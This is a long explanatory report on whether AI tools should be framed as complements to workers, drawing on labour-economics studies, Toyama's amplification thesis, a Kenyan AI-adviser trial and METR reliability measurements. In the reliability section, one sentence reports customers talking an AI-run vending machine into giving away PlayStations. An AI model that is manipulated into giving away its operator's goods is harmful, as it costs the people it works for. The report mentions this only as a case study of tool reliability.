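# Should AI tools be framed as complements to workers rather than replacements? The arguments and the evidence from deployment

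## What it means for AI to complement or replace a worker

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools draft letters, answer customers, read scans and write software. People who build, buy or regulate these tools often say they should help workers, not replace them. This report calls that position the complement framing. The idea is older than modern AI. In 1960 the computer scientist J.C.R. Licklider hoped for a close partnership between human brains and computing machines, which Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, cite as a forerunner of their own proposals. The worry that machines will replace workers is also old. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson set up a commission to ask whether productivity was rising so fast that it would outrun the demand for labour. Autor (2015), in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs*, recounts its conclusion that "technology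 eliminates jobs, not work" and its recommendations, which reportedly included a guaranteed minimum income for every family.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studies 5,172 customer support workers at a large software company that introduced a language-model assistant in stages. The assistant monitored chats with customers and suggested replies, but workers remained responsible for the conversations and could edit or ignore the suggestions. Workers with access to the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour.

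This tool helps the support agent who uses it, but the company could use a 15% rise in issues resolved per hour either to improve service or to provide the same service with fewer people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell which happened, because their data did not cover wages or the firm's overall demand for labour. They thought firms might hire more novices, since novices had become more productive, or might look for systems that replace labour altogether.

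### Tasks, jobs and two pairs of words

A job is a bundle of tasks, which are single activities such as reading a complaint, finding the fix, typing the reply or deciding whether to grant a refund. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) describes an occupation as a combination of many jobs with different mixes of tasks. Two people with the same job title may therefore lose quite different parts of their day to a machine.

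Augmentation and automation describe how people use a tool. In augmentation a person does the task with the tool, while in automation they hand the task over to it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applies roughly this distinction to records of how people use Claude. It counts a conversation as augmentation when the user learns something, works through a task in several rounds or gets feedback. Such conversations made up just over half of those on its chat site at the start of 2026.

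A tool complements workers if wider use raises demand for their labour by making it more valuable, and substitutes for them if wider use lowers that demand by doing work they used to do. The support assistant clearly augments workers, but whether it also complements them depends on what happens to hiring and pay, which can't be determined by watching someone use it.

A tool can substitute for a worker in one task and still complement the worker in the job as a whole. An AI assistant in customer support recalls the fix and writes the reply in the worker's place. The worker then spends more of each hour on the remaining tasks, such as working out what customers are asking or calming angry ones, and serves more customers. Autor argues that automation generally raises the value of the tasks it cannot take over. He draws on Michael Kremer's O-ring model, in which one failed step ruins the whole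 product. Improving a worker's step does little if the other steps are likely to fail, so it becomes more valuable once machines make those steps reliable.

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, also account for the worker's limited time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can give more attention to the others and do them better, so labour income can rise even as the machine does more of the work. They conclude that the usual exposure scores, which add up how many of an occupation's tasks AI could do, will overstate job losses wherever tasks depend on one another. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, found a similar pattern inside firms. Higher average exposure lowered demand for an occupation, but where a few tasks accounted for most of the exposure, workers could shift their effort to the others, which offset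 part of the loss. Firms that adopted AI also grew, and the overall effect on employment was modest despite strong substitution in individual tasks.

The effect on workers also depends on which tasks the machine takes over. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares two occupations that lost routine work to computers. Accounting clerks lost mostly their easier tasks, such as basic bookkeeping, and kept the problem-solving that takes training. Inventory clerks lost their harder tasks, such as checking stock against specifications, and kept the counting and stocking. Everyone in an occupation has to be able to do all the tasks that remain, so fewer people qualify when those tasks are harder and more qualify when they are easier. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, while their typical hourly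 pay, after inflation, rose from $13.07 to $18.17. The number of stock and inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million, while their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43.

These figures don't fit neatly into either category. Computers made the remaining accounting clerks' expertise more valuable, as a complement should, but there were half a million fewer clerks. Autor and Thompson attribute the decline to the higher bar for entry. They concede that clerks may instead have become so productive that they exhausted the demand for bookkeeping, a possibility their model rules out by assuming that demand for an occupation's output responds strongly to price. Pay can shift even if AI automates nothing. In *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) model tools that only augment workers, and wage inequality in their model still depends on how many workers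 crowd into the same narrow set of tasks.

### One hundred support workers

A tool that makes workers more productive can affect the number of jobs in three ways. The firm needs fewer workers for each unit of output. Its costs fall, which may lower prices and raise demand. New tasks may also appear, such as checking the tool's answers or writing the material it draws on. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, call the loss of tasks to machines displacement and the arrival of new human tasks reinstatement.

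An invented company illustrates the first two forces. It has 100 support workers and sells answers to customers' questions. It gives the workers an AI assistant that raises output per worker by 15%. This figure is realistic, since most experiments in real workplaces find gains of 15% to 30%, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose wages are the company's only cost, pay per worker stays the same, and the company passes the whole saving on to customers. Each answer now takes 1/1.15 as much labour, so its price falls by 13%.

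How many more answers customers then buy depends on the elasticity of demand, which is roughly the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. At an elasticity of zero, people buy the same amount at any price, as they more or less do with table salt. At 1, sales rise just enough after a price cut to keep customers' total spending the same, and above 1, their total spending rises.

| Elasticity of demand | Answers sold (100 before) | Workers needed (100 before) |
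|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 87 |
| 0.5 | 107 | 93 |
| 1 | 115 | 100 |
| 2 | 132 | 115 |

The number of workers is 100 × 1.15^(ε − 1), where ε is the elasticity. Wages are the only cost, so all customer spending goes to wages. If spending stays the same, it pays for the same 100 workers. If it rises by 15%, it pays for 115. If customers want no more answers than before, they save money and 13 people lose their jobs. The assistant is the same in every row of the table, and workers are always free to ignore it, so how a tool is used does not determine how many people are employed.

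These assumptions favor the workers. If the company keeps the saving as profit, the price does not change, and it needs 87 workers whatever the elasticity. If wages are only half of its costs, the price falls by about 6.5%, and even with an elasticity of 2 it needs just under 100. Companies also seldom charge for support by the answer, and cheaper answers don't give customers more problems to report. Demand then depends on how much support the company chooses to provide, such as whether it uses the saving to open at night or to offer a chat where it had only a help page.

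Bank tellers are the best-known case in which demand did grow. Autor, drawing on work by James Bessen, reports that the number of cash machines in the United States quadrupled between 1995 and 2010, to about 400,000. Between 1988 and 2004 the average branch lost over a third of its tellers. But cash machines made branches cheaper to run, deregulation let banks open more of them, and the number of urban branches rose by more than 40%. Teller employment rose from 500,000 in 1980 to about 550,000 in 2010, more slowly than the labour force as a whole. The job also shifted from handling cash towards selling loans and credit cards, and Autor notes that a teller who could count money but not sell was unlikely to do well. These numbers stop in 2010, before phones took over much of everyday banking, so they don't show that demand will always keep up.

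In the 100-worker example, every extra answer needs a person because the tool only assists. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI can fill whole positions, and there an elasticity somewhat above 1 does not prevent unemployment from rising. At 1.5, where the formula above would give 107 workers, unemployment rises by 7.2 percentage points, more because firms hire less than because they dismiss workers. At 4 the rise is 0.7 points, and at 8 it is indistinguishable from zero. AI ends up doing about a third of the work in every case, but it takes existing positions when firms cannot grow quickly enough to put it in new ones.

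New tasks are the hardest of the three forces to predict. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that they always raise the demand for labour, but attribute slower employment growth over the three decades before 2019 to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement of labour through new tasks, and sluggish productivity. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) models AI as lowering the cost of existing production and making new projects worth starting. Because those projects take time to develop, job losses appear before job creation in the model. A fall in employment in the first years of a technology therefore doesn't show whether the jobs will later return.

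### Three claims inside the framing

People who say that AI should complement workers may be giving advice to developers, predicting what will happen to jobs, or telling users how to treat a tool. These are separate claims. The invented company could follow the advice fully, honestly tell its staff that the assistant is only an aid, and still let 13 of them go.

As a design rule, the framing means building tools that keep the person in the task. Acemoglu and colleagues, who sort technologies into five categories by their effect on labour, defend the rule partly on grounds of reliability. A tool that works alone has to be nearly flawless because nobody is there to catch its mistakes. A stethoscope can help a doctor even though it is far from infallible. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) extends the rule to testing and proposes benchmarks that measure what people and AI gain by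 working together.

The relevant evidence compares the person alone, the tool alone and the two together on the same cases. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled more than 100 experiments and, as Brynjolfsson and colleagues report, found that the combination did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. This is a serious problem for anyone who defends keeping a person in the task on grounds of accuracy. The support-centre study does not resolve it, because it compared workers with and without the assistant but never tested the assistant alone. The reliability argument also weakens as the tools get better at working unaided. Developers may still want a person in the task so that somebody is accountable, or so that the skill survives, but those reasons need their own tests, such as whether workers still spot a bad suggestion after a year of good ones.

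In May 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, suggested that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10%, which could grow to fill the working day. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, replies that lawyers in that position might have less legal work to do, and there might be fewer of them. A trial of a tool, however well run, cannot settle which outcome will occur, because that requires several years of records on employment, hours, pay and hiring, along with some estimate of how demand responds to price. Gans warns that payroll data can miss changes in the intensity and content of the work. For now, economists agree much less about jobs than about output. Chandar, in *AI and the Supply and Demand for Labor*, describes a panel of 16 economists who all expected AI to raise productivity. Five of them, including Chandar, forecast a net loss of jobs, eight forecast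 no change and two forecast growth.

Users are told to treat the tool as a fallible aid and to check its output. The useful evidence here is a log of how people respond to good and bad suggestions. In the support centre, the most skilled workers followed the assistant more and more closely, even though they were free to ignore it and its suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Conversely, users who are less accurate than the tool will overrule good advice if they take the warning to heart. How much users should distrust the tool depends on their own error rate and the tool's on a given task, and the tool's rate can change with its next update.

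## The argument that technology amplifies human intent and capacity

One of the main arguments for the complement framing comes from development work and is older than chatbots. The computer scientist Kentaro Toyama helped found Microsoft's research lab in India in 2005 and worked on more than 50 projects there that applied digital technology to the problems of poor communities. He told Noor Hindi, in the profile *Are we doomed by AI?* (2026), that the vast majority succeeded as research but had no effect in the real world. The obstacles were human, such as people's lack of schooling and organisations that were corrupt or barely functioned.

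*Technology as Amplifier in International Development* (2011) argues that technology multiplies what people can already do, rather than adding to it, in whatever direction they already want to go. It therefore "cannot substitute for missing institutional capacity and human intent". If this amplification thesis holds for AI, developers who try to replace a missing nurse or teacher will fail, and the tools worth building are those that help a competent person.

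Toyama was arguing against people who expect technology to do some good everywhere. Nicholas Negroponte, for instance, founded One Laptop per Child in the belief that children in poor countries needed the newest hardware and software. If a laptop adds a fixed benefit to any school, even one whose teachers rarely show up, the sensible policy is to hand out as many laptops as possible, which is much easier than educating the same number of children. Toyama calls this reasoning the "myth of scale".

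### What Toyama built on

Philip Agre, who studied the internet's role in politics, wrote that it "changes nothing on its own, but it can amplify existing forces". It mostly helped people who already took an interest in politics to find political information and form coalitions. Mark Warschauer similarly concluded that computers improved education in well-run schools with strong teachers, but had no effect or a harmful one in schools that were struggling with the basics. In 1970 Phillip Tichenor and colleagues proposed that better-educated people absorb more from the mass media, so a public information campaign can teach everyone something and still widen the gap in knowledge. Toyama extended these ideas to the use of technology in international development. He also noted that economists had long modelled output as the product of technology and human capital.

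His main example is the telecentre, an internet café that a government or charity sets up in a poor village to speed its development. Enthusiasts wanted one in each of India's 640,000 villages, and one paper suggested that telecentres could double rural incomes. There were successes. In south India, a farmer saved an okra crop worth over a hundred dollars to him by consulting a university expert by video. But most telecentres could not cover running costs of about $100 a month, and many closed within months or years. The few that did well nearly always had a devoted non-profit or a talented entrepreneur behind them.

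Toyama applied the same reasoning to Digital Green, a project from his lab that spreads farming advice through locally made videos. In a passage quoted in the World Bank's *Technophiles, beware*, he wrote that the project's reach was limited by the number of groups already doing good work with farmers, not by the number of camcorders. The researchers behind ASHABot, a chatbot for village health workers in India, later used his phrase.

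### Access, capacity and motivation

Toyama thinks technology usually widens the gap between rich and poor, and the first of his three mechanisms is differential access. Technology costs money to buy, run and replace, and companies design it for customers who can pay. Africa has over 2,000 languages, but almost all the software in use there when he wrote was in European ones. Use of generative AI has also started out unequal. According to the World Bank, nearly a quarter of internet users in high-income countries were using it by early 2025, against less than 1% in low-income countries. Kerche and Graham (2026), in *New study finds that ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities*, report that ChatGPT's answers systematically favour wealthier, Western regions.

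Gaps in access can close, though. According to a World Bank article on Kenya, only one Kenyan in a thousand had a mobile phone in 1999, and the first customers of M-PESA, the mobile money service launched in 2007, were better off than most. Mobile money then spread quickly to the poor, and 73% of Kenyan adults came to use it. Toyama would reply that people with the same tool still differ in what they can do with it.

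He calls this differential capacity and illustrates it with a thought experiment. A university researcher and a poor farmer from a remote village each get 24 hours to raise money for charity, using identical computers with an internet connection. The researcher will raise far more, thanks to a better education and better-connected friends.

The remaining mechanism is differential motivation. Where villagers had access to a computer, young men mostly used it for games, films and pornography, and neglected the language lessons that might have raised their incomes. Toyama doesn't blame them, since well-paid office workers don't spend their evenings on budgeting lessons either, and someone who has watched pests and weather ruin harvests no matter what they did has little reason to believe that effort pays.

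### Two workers and three kinds of tool

Suppose one worker can solve 10 problems an hour and another can solve 2. A tool might add 3 to what each can do, or multiply it by 1.5. Or it might be good enough on its own to bring anyone who uses it up to at least 8.

| Tool | Stronger worker | Weaker worker | Gap | Gain, stronger | Gain, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 2 | 8 | – | – |
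| Adds 3 | 13 | 5 | 8 | 30% | 150% |
| Multiplies by 1.5 | 15 | 3 | 12 | 50% | 50% |
| Lifts to at least 8 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 0% | 300% |

The multiplying tool widens the gap from 8 to 12 problems, as Toyama expects, but the stronger worker still solves five times as many as the weaker one. The ratio grows only if the stronger worker also has better access, more drive or a bigger multiplier. A worker who can solve no problems alone solves 3 with the adding tool and none with the multiplying one, which is what Toyama means when he says that technology cannot supply missing capacity.

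The tool that lifts everyone to 8 does supply ability. Even a worker with none reaches 8, so if solving problems is the whole job, the firm can let the tool do it alone. The weaker worker keeps a role only if the job includes other tasks that the tool does badly. Evidence that AI levels up weak workers therefore undermines Toyama's thesis, but it gives little reason to hope that the tools will complement those workers.

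### An AI adviser for Kenyan businesses

Early experiments with conversational AI fit the bottom row of the table better than they fit multiplication. Novices gained the most from the assistant in the support centre described earlier, and the same was true in experiments on business writing and consulting. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this pattern would hold for work as open-ended as running a business.

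Researchers recruited 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, from fast-food joints to poultry farms, through Facebook advertisements in 2023. The median owner was 26, had a college degree and had been in business for a year, so the results may not carry over to people with little schooling. After three rounds of surveys, the researchers randomly gave about half of the owners free, unlimited access to a WhatsApp adviser that ran on GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model. The prompt included information about Kenyan small businesses, so that the adviser would suggest a savings club rather than venture capital to an owner who needed money. It answered each question with three to five suggestions. The other owners received a standard business guide, which only one person in the whole sample mentioned when describing changes to their business.

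The researchers then tracked revenue and profit for two months. The journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports no detectable effect on average. But the adviser made owners who were in the weaker half before the trial do nearly 10% worse, while those in the stronger half may have done over 15% better. The researchers planned this comparison before they saw the results. The evidence for the loss is stronger, because in the working paper the range of plausible values for the strong owners' gain just includes zero.

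Everyone in the adviser group had the same access, and the weaker owners used it at least as much, sending an average of 18.6 messages compared with 15.5 for the stronger owners. A model trained to tell strong owners from weak ones did no better than chance, whether it used their questions or the answers they received. But the owners made different choices. Weak owners tended to cut prices and buy advertising, which the adviser suggested to almost everyone, while strong owners picked ideas that suited their own business. One found another source of power for blackouts. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* (2026), an article for managers, describes a cybercafe owner who began renting out gaming accessories.

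Because access and effort were nearly equal, capacity is the most likely reason for the split, and the trial is about as good a test of that part of Toyama's theory as anyone has run. The result is also worse for weaker performers than his theory predicts. With these multipliers, the stronger of the two imaginary workers would go from 10 to 11.5 and the weaker from 2 to 1.8, whereas a single multiplier would raise both or lower both. Toyama's website does allow for "little or negative impact" where people are "indifferent, dysfunctional, or corrupt", but the weaker owners were none of those things; they were worse at telling which advice to ignore.

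Otis and colleagues think this explains the difference from the earlier experiments. Someone who needs a press release can use a good draft almost unchanged, while a shop owner gets about two dozen suggestions and must choose among them. If they are right, the same chatbot can improve everyone's work at one task and widen the differences between people at another. Their explanation also fits Autor's argument that automation raises the value of the tasks it leaves to people, since producing ideas took almost no effort and choosing among them mattered more. However, they are comparing separate studies, and nobody in the trial received a narrow task. GPT-4 also had no information about a business except what its owner typed. A current model that could read the accounts might itself advise against the price cut, and the researchers suggest giving such tools more of this information.

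### Students and programmers

In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) tried to identify which human capacity matters. They asked 179 students at Texas A&M University, most of them engineering undergraduates, to spend at least three hours a day for three days learning how large language models work. Some could use only the free version of ChatGPT, and the rest could use anything except a language model. The ChatGPT users averaged 56% on the final exam, against 48% for the others. The comparison is a little shaky because 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only 9 dropped out of the group with it.

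Anand and Idan found that neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted which students gained from ChatGPT, which counts against a simple version of amplification. Gains were instead predicted by skill in prompting a model and in filtering and checking its answers, which they call AI interaction competence. Beginners gained more than advanced students, but only if they had this skill. The paper is unclear about how the skill was measured. It lists the skill among the things students rated in themselves, but later says that it was inferred from behaviour and that students were never asked to rate it. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) makes the related argument that working well with a chatbot takes something like theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others know and think.

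They also tried to help beginners who had ChatGPT. An extra hour of study a day made no difference. A roadmap of the main topics, in a recommended order, raised the average score from 38% to 45%, narrowed the spread of scores, and helped students with little AI skill the most. The statistical evidence for the roadmap is weak, but an easy design change that helps the least skilled fits the idea that amplification depends partly on how people build the tool.

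*Who is using AI to code?* (2026) used a trained classifier to detect AI-written Python functions in the public work of 160,097 developers. It estimates that AI raised quarterly output by 3.6%, and the gains appear to have gone to experienced developers. The tools were not assigned at random, so this evidence is weaker than the evidence from Kenya, but programming also requires people to judge the tool's output.

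### Could any evidence refute the thesis?

Boston Review published a less academic version of Toyama's argument in late 2010, with eight replies. The economist Dean Karlan agreed with nearly all of it but thought some technologies work whoever is in charge of them, such as phone services that tell people market prices, which don't need a motivated charity or government behind them. The political scientist Archon Fung objected that nobody can define capacity apart from a particular technology, and gave the example of his three-year-old son, who had no trouble finding and playing a favourite game on an iPhone. Fung proposed "affirmative-action engineering", meaning technology designed to be of special value to the least advantaged, and the students' roadmap is a small example of this.

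Negroponte took a harder line, comparing laptops to vaccines at a panel that December, according to The Jester (2010), the name under which Toyama blogged. A vaccine is a fair example of a technology that does not depend on the user's competence, since it protects a patient who knows nothing about immunology. But people still have to deliver and administer it, and Toyama's paper lists a national vaccination programme among the things technology cannot make up for.

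The economist Jenny Aker pointed out in her Boston Review reply that nobody knows how poor Niger would have been without mobile phones. She also had evidence that phones had helped adults there learn to read. Toyama answered in *Kentaro Toyama Responds* that the charity Catholic Relief Services had been running an intensive eight-month literacy course, and that the phones had only made it work better. That is a fair reading of the project, but he also concluded that the technology is useless without an effective course. Testing that would require giving phones to people who get no classes. He explained M-PESA as an amplifier of the existing custom of sending money home to the countryside. But almost every successful product serves some wish that people already had, so the same kind of explanation would fit nearly all of them. The telecentre example has a similar problem, because it is easy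 to identify a capable, motivated manager once the centre has survived.

Researchers can test the thesis by measuring capacity before anyone gets the tool and then assigning the tool at random. Toyama cites trials of this kind by the economist Leigh Linden, who found that computers in Indian and Colombian schools helped when they supplemented a teacher's lessons and did harm when they replaced the teacher. The Kenyan trial also meets this standard and mostly supports the thesis, but the novices' gains at the support centre are evidence against it. Toyama could reply that the assistant amplified the firm's capacity. That may well be true, but then he could no longer predict that the gap between strong and weak workers will widen. He could also return to his website's wording, that technology amplifies human forces "for the most part". That qualification is reasonable, but it means that no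 single counterexample can refute the thesis. A defender might name a new capacity after seeing the results, such as AI interaction competence, but this would not test the thesis, because some trait will nearly always separate the people who gained from those who did not.

Toyama's recent remarks on AI challenge his thesis more than his critics did. In the University of Michigan School of Information's *Challenges and opportunities for AI* (2023), he repeats that technology amplifies the human forces already present, but also says that machines could come to do "pretty much everything that we think of as work", in some cases better than people. Such machines would supply capacity of their own, rather than only amplify that of workers. He can still hold that they amplify intent, but the intent need not be the worker's. His 2011 paper covered institutions as well as individuals, and a capable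 tool would also amplify a company's intent to answer its customers with fewer staff.

He still wants people to do the work themselves, but his reason has changed. In 2011 he argued that the tool would fail without a capable person, whereas he now worries about what happens to the person when the tool works. "We lose something in not doing it ourselves," he told Hindi about letting ChatGPT write first drafts, and he bans laptops and phones from some of his classes.

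## The proposal for pro-worker AI and its critics

Toyama distrusted plans to replace missing teachers and officials with technology because he expected them to fail. Acemoglu and colleagues, the economists who make the other main argument for the complement framing, worry more about tools that succeed. Their February 2026 paper for the Hamilton Project at the Brookings Institution defines pro-worker technologies as those that make human skills and expertise "more valuable by expanding worker capabilities".

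The proposal defines expertise as the know-how a particular task requires. It earns a good wage only if the task is worth paying for and few people can do it. School crossing guards and air traffic controllers both prevent collisions, but guards earn around $40,000 a year in the United States and controllers about $145,000. A school that runs short of guards can train parents in a few days, while a controller needs years of classes and apprenticeship. A tool that let anyone direct aircraft after three days' training would therefore cut controllers' pay, even if airports hired more of them.

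### Five kinds of technology

Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies by what they do to the value of expertise, and they take most of their examples from electricians' work.

| Category | Example | Value of expertise | Pro-worker? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Electric cable stripper replaces a hand tool | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
| Capital-augmenting | Lighter, faster electric stripper | May rise or fall | Ambiguous |
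| Automating | Robot that installs cable | Falls | No |
| Expertise-levelling | Blood oximeter | Rises for newcomers, may fall for incumbents | Ambiguous |
| New task-creating | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Rises | Yes |

A better cable stripper, whether it replaces a hand tool or an older electric one, lets electricians do the same tasks faster. Their pay then depends on the elasticity of demand, as in the example of the hundred support workers. If the price of installing cable falls faster than output rises, electricians earn less. A cable-laying robot is worse for them, because even a boom in cabling would create no cable-laying work for electricians. As with the accounting and inventory clerks, it also matters which task the tool automates. Hollywood screenwriters welcomed word processors but resisted AI, with a long strike in 2023, because studios pay them for crafting stories,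 not typing.

The oximeter, a device that reads blood oxygen through the skin, lets a medical technician do a job that used to require someone to draw blood, a laboratory to analyse it and a doctor or nurse to interpret the result. The technician gains, but the other workers' skills become less scarce and so somewhat less valuable, unless they can move on to harder work.

Ethernet and fibre optics, by contrast, required skills that nobody had needed before, so electricians who learned them took no work from anyone. Acemoglu and colleagues report that more than six in ten American workers in 2018 had specialties that did not exist in 1940. They also concede that new work is not always good work. Amazon created more than 1.5 million jobs between 2000 and 2024, but most were in warehouses and delivery, where many people already had the skills and pay was low. Since 1980, much of the new work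 has been in professional, technical and managerial jobs, while automation has mostly displaced factory and clerical workers. "Unambiguously pro-worker" thus describes the effect on total demand for labour, and does not mean that the people who lost their jobs will benefit.

### Three tools for aircraft mechanics

The United States has about 161,000 aircraft mechanics, who need special training and federal certification and earn a median of $79,000. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine three AI tools for these workers. One, the Aviation Maintenance Automator, would use cameras, microphones and heat sensors mounted on a hard hat to guide "any kid with a screwdriver" through an inspection or repair. Airlines might hire more mechanics, since each could do more work, but they would have no reason to pay for skills the job no longer required.

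Their AMT Assistant (for aircraft mechanics and technicians) is designed for people who already know the trade. The mechanic uploads photographs, diagnostic data and notes, and the tool recommends tests and procedures, fills in paperwork and generates practice cases. Mechanics can then take on rare faults that were previously beyond them. Mechanics work alongside both tools, but the AMT Assistant requires them to know more.

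Even the Assistant gets a mixed verdict, because it also lets novices compete for work that used to go to experienced mechanics. Only AMT Liftoff, which trains aircraft mechanics to maintain spacecraft, passes the test outright, because Acemoglu and colleagues assume that almost nobody does that work yet. They admit that today's trainees, once established in the job, may resent a later version that trains newcomers even faster. They say this worries them less, but it means that the same training software could no longer pass outright once the occupation fills up.

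Their real examples are hard to classify for similar reasons. Schneider Electric's assistant for electricians and engineers reportedly halves the time engineers spend writing maintenance reports, but nobody has data on its effect on wages. Food couriers in China have to phone customers to get into buildings, which put couriers with hearing impairments at a disadvantage until one platform added a chatbot that converts speech to text and back. These couriers' customer reviews then caught up with those of other couriers. Acemoglu and colleagues count the chatbot as pro-worker because it makes these couriers' delivery skills more useful. By their own categories, though, it looks like expertise-levelling, because phoning customers was an existing task and couriers who hear well now face stronger competition.

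### Can expertise spread and stay valuable?

The economist Joshua Gans, co-author of the O-ring paper described earlier, says the proposal "very much annoyed" him. He objects that its definition contains a paradox. Expanding workers' capabilities spreads expertise to more people, but expertise normally commands a high price because few people have it.

Suppose 100 experts earn $40 an hour and 100 novices earn $20, and a tool lets the novices do expert work. If the wage for that work settles at $32, each expert loses $8, each novice gains $12, and combined pay rises from $6,000 to $6,400 an hour. If it settles at $28, the novices still gain, but combined pay falls to $5,600. Gans compares this to a monopoly, which earns more profit than a competitive industry would. Workers as a group can likewise earn more when fewer of them can do the job.

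He then points out that his own occupation, teaching, levels expertise. Literate people did very well when they were few, and mass schooling ended that advantage. Nobody concludes that universal education was bad for workers, so he sees no reason to hesitate over software with the same effect.

Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this by saying that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" are not always the same thing. By "ambiguous" they mean that some workers lose, as literate people did when schools opened. Tools that create new tasks also avoid the paradox, since demand for the new expertise grows along with the number of people who have it. But a government choosing which tools to promote needs to know which ones are desirable. If a tool can raise novices' pay, lower prices and still fall short of the pro-worker standard, that standard is a poor guide for spending public money.

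Gans also doubts that anyone can apply the categories in advance. One of the paper's examples is a teaching aid that would read pupils' quizzes and suggest how to group the pupils. Its designers, who include Acemoglu and colleagues, think schools might want more teachers as a result. Gans would like to believe this, but he argues that the tool might also let more people teach effectively, which would make it another case of expertise-levelling.

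### The Turing Trap

Gans had already opposed a similar argument, which Erik Brynjolfsson made in *The Turing Trap* (2022). Brynjolfsson, who later co-wrote the support-centre study, criticised AI researchers for trying to imitate humans. Alan Turing had proposed in 1950 to judge a machine by whether its conversation could pass for a person's. Brynjolfsson argued that as machines get better at imitating workers, workers lose bargaining power, and with it political power. He called this a trap because people without economic or political power can't insist on a share of the wealth or change the system that produces it. In his view, workers whom technology augments remain indispensable, so they keep a claim on what they help to make.

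Brynjolfsson also thought automation was the less ambitious goal. If an inventor had automated every task that ancient Greeks performed, from herding sheep to making pots, the Greeks would have had plenty of leisure but no modern medicine or transport. Most gains since then have come from doing things people could not do before. Acemoglu and colleagues similarly call incremental automation "somewhat overrated".

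Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb replied in *Do We Want Less Automation?* (2023) that automating one person's task can augment another's work. In one of their examples, London cab drivers spent years memorising the city's streets. Navigation software automated that task, so people who could drive but had never learned the streets could now carry passengers. On this view, it matters little whether a developer set out to copy a human skill. The effect on inequality depends on who had that skill and how many other people could do the rest of the job.

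Acemoglu and colleagues discuss the same industry and accept most of these facts. They report that the number of taxi drivers and chauffeurs in the United States rose from about 289,000 in 2000 to 780,000 in 2018, while their average earnings fell from 67% to 55% of the economy-wide average. (The main text of their paper puts the rise at around 60%, but these counts imply 170%.) They agree that the newcomers vastly outnumber the drivers who lost out, but they don't call ride-hailing pro-worker, because it turned the drivers' expertise into a commodity. The two sides disagree about whether to judge a technology by its effect on the price of existing expertise or by the opportunities it gives everybody else.

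Agrawal et al. are right that a tool's design doesn't reveal who will gain from it. But automation can only augment other workers while there is a task left for them, and driverless taxis are now taking over the driving as well. Something similar may be happening among AI researchers. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked its researchers what they would hypothetically give up to keep their coding agents, and the median answer was 30% of their team's computing power or 40% of its headcount. The agents evidently augment these researchers, who also seem to regard them as a substitute for many colleagues.

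### How reliable does a tool have to be?

Acemoglu and colleagues think AI will prove better at collaborating with people than at automating their work, because it does not follow fixed rules and so is less trustworthy when it acts alone. A spreadsheet that invented figures or a robot surgeon that failed mid-operation would be unacceptable. Customers talked one AI-run vending machine into giving away PlayStations and stocking live fish. A collaborative tool can be imperfect and still help, as a stethoscope does, because the user supplies the judgement.

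This argument depends on how often AI fails, which has been changing quickly. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's chart with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the horizon of the leading models doubled every four months on the original chart, and the update found some capabilities still improving exponentially.

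However, the horizon shrinks fast as the required success rate rises. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the horizon at success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon, the length of task a model completes half the time, and β measures how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on this measure in March 2026, h was 12 hours and the 80% horizon was a little over one hour, which implies a β of about 0.58. With these values, the formula gives the following horizons.

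| Required success rate | Longest task, Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1.1 hours |
| 90% | 16 minutes |
| 95% | 4.5 minutes |
| 99% | 16 seconds |

The figures in the lower rows are rough. Other reasonable curves up to double the 80% figure, and this curve handles models' occasional failures on very easy tasks badly. Still, the figures support the economists' case as it stood when the economists wrote. A model that could often do a day and a half of someone's work could not be left to do five minutes of it unsupervised if one failure in a hundred was too many. METR mentions research that puts the human failure rate on trivial tasks between 1 in 200 and 1 in 100, so the fair comparison for an automating tool is the worker's error rate.

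The table can also be used to estimate how long the argument might last. If β stays the same, every row doubles whenever the top one does. On METR's original chart, the horizon doubles every four months. At that pace, the 95% horizon would grow from 4.5 minutes to an eight-hour working day in a little over two years from March 2026, and the 99% horizon would reach eight hours in about three and a half years. These estimates are extrapolations and cover only tasks whose results can be checked.

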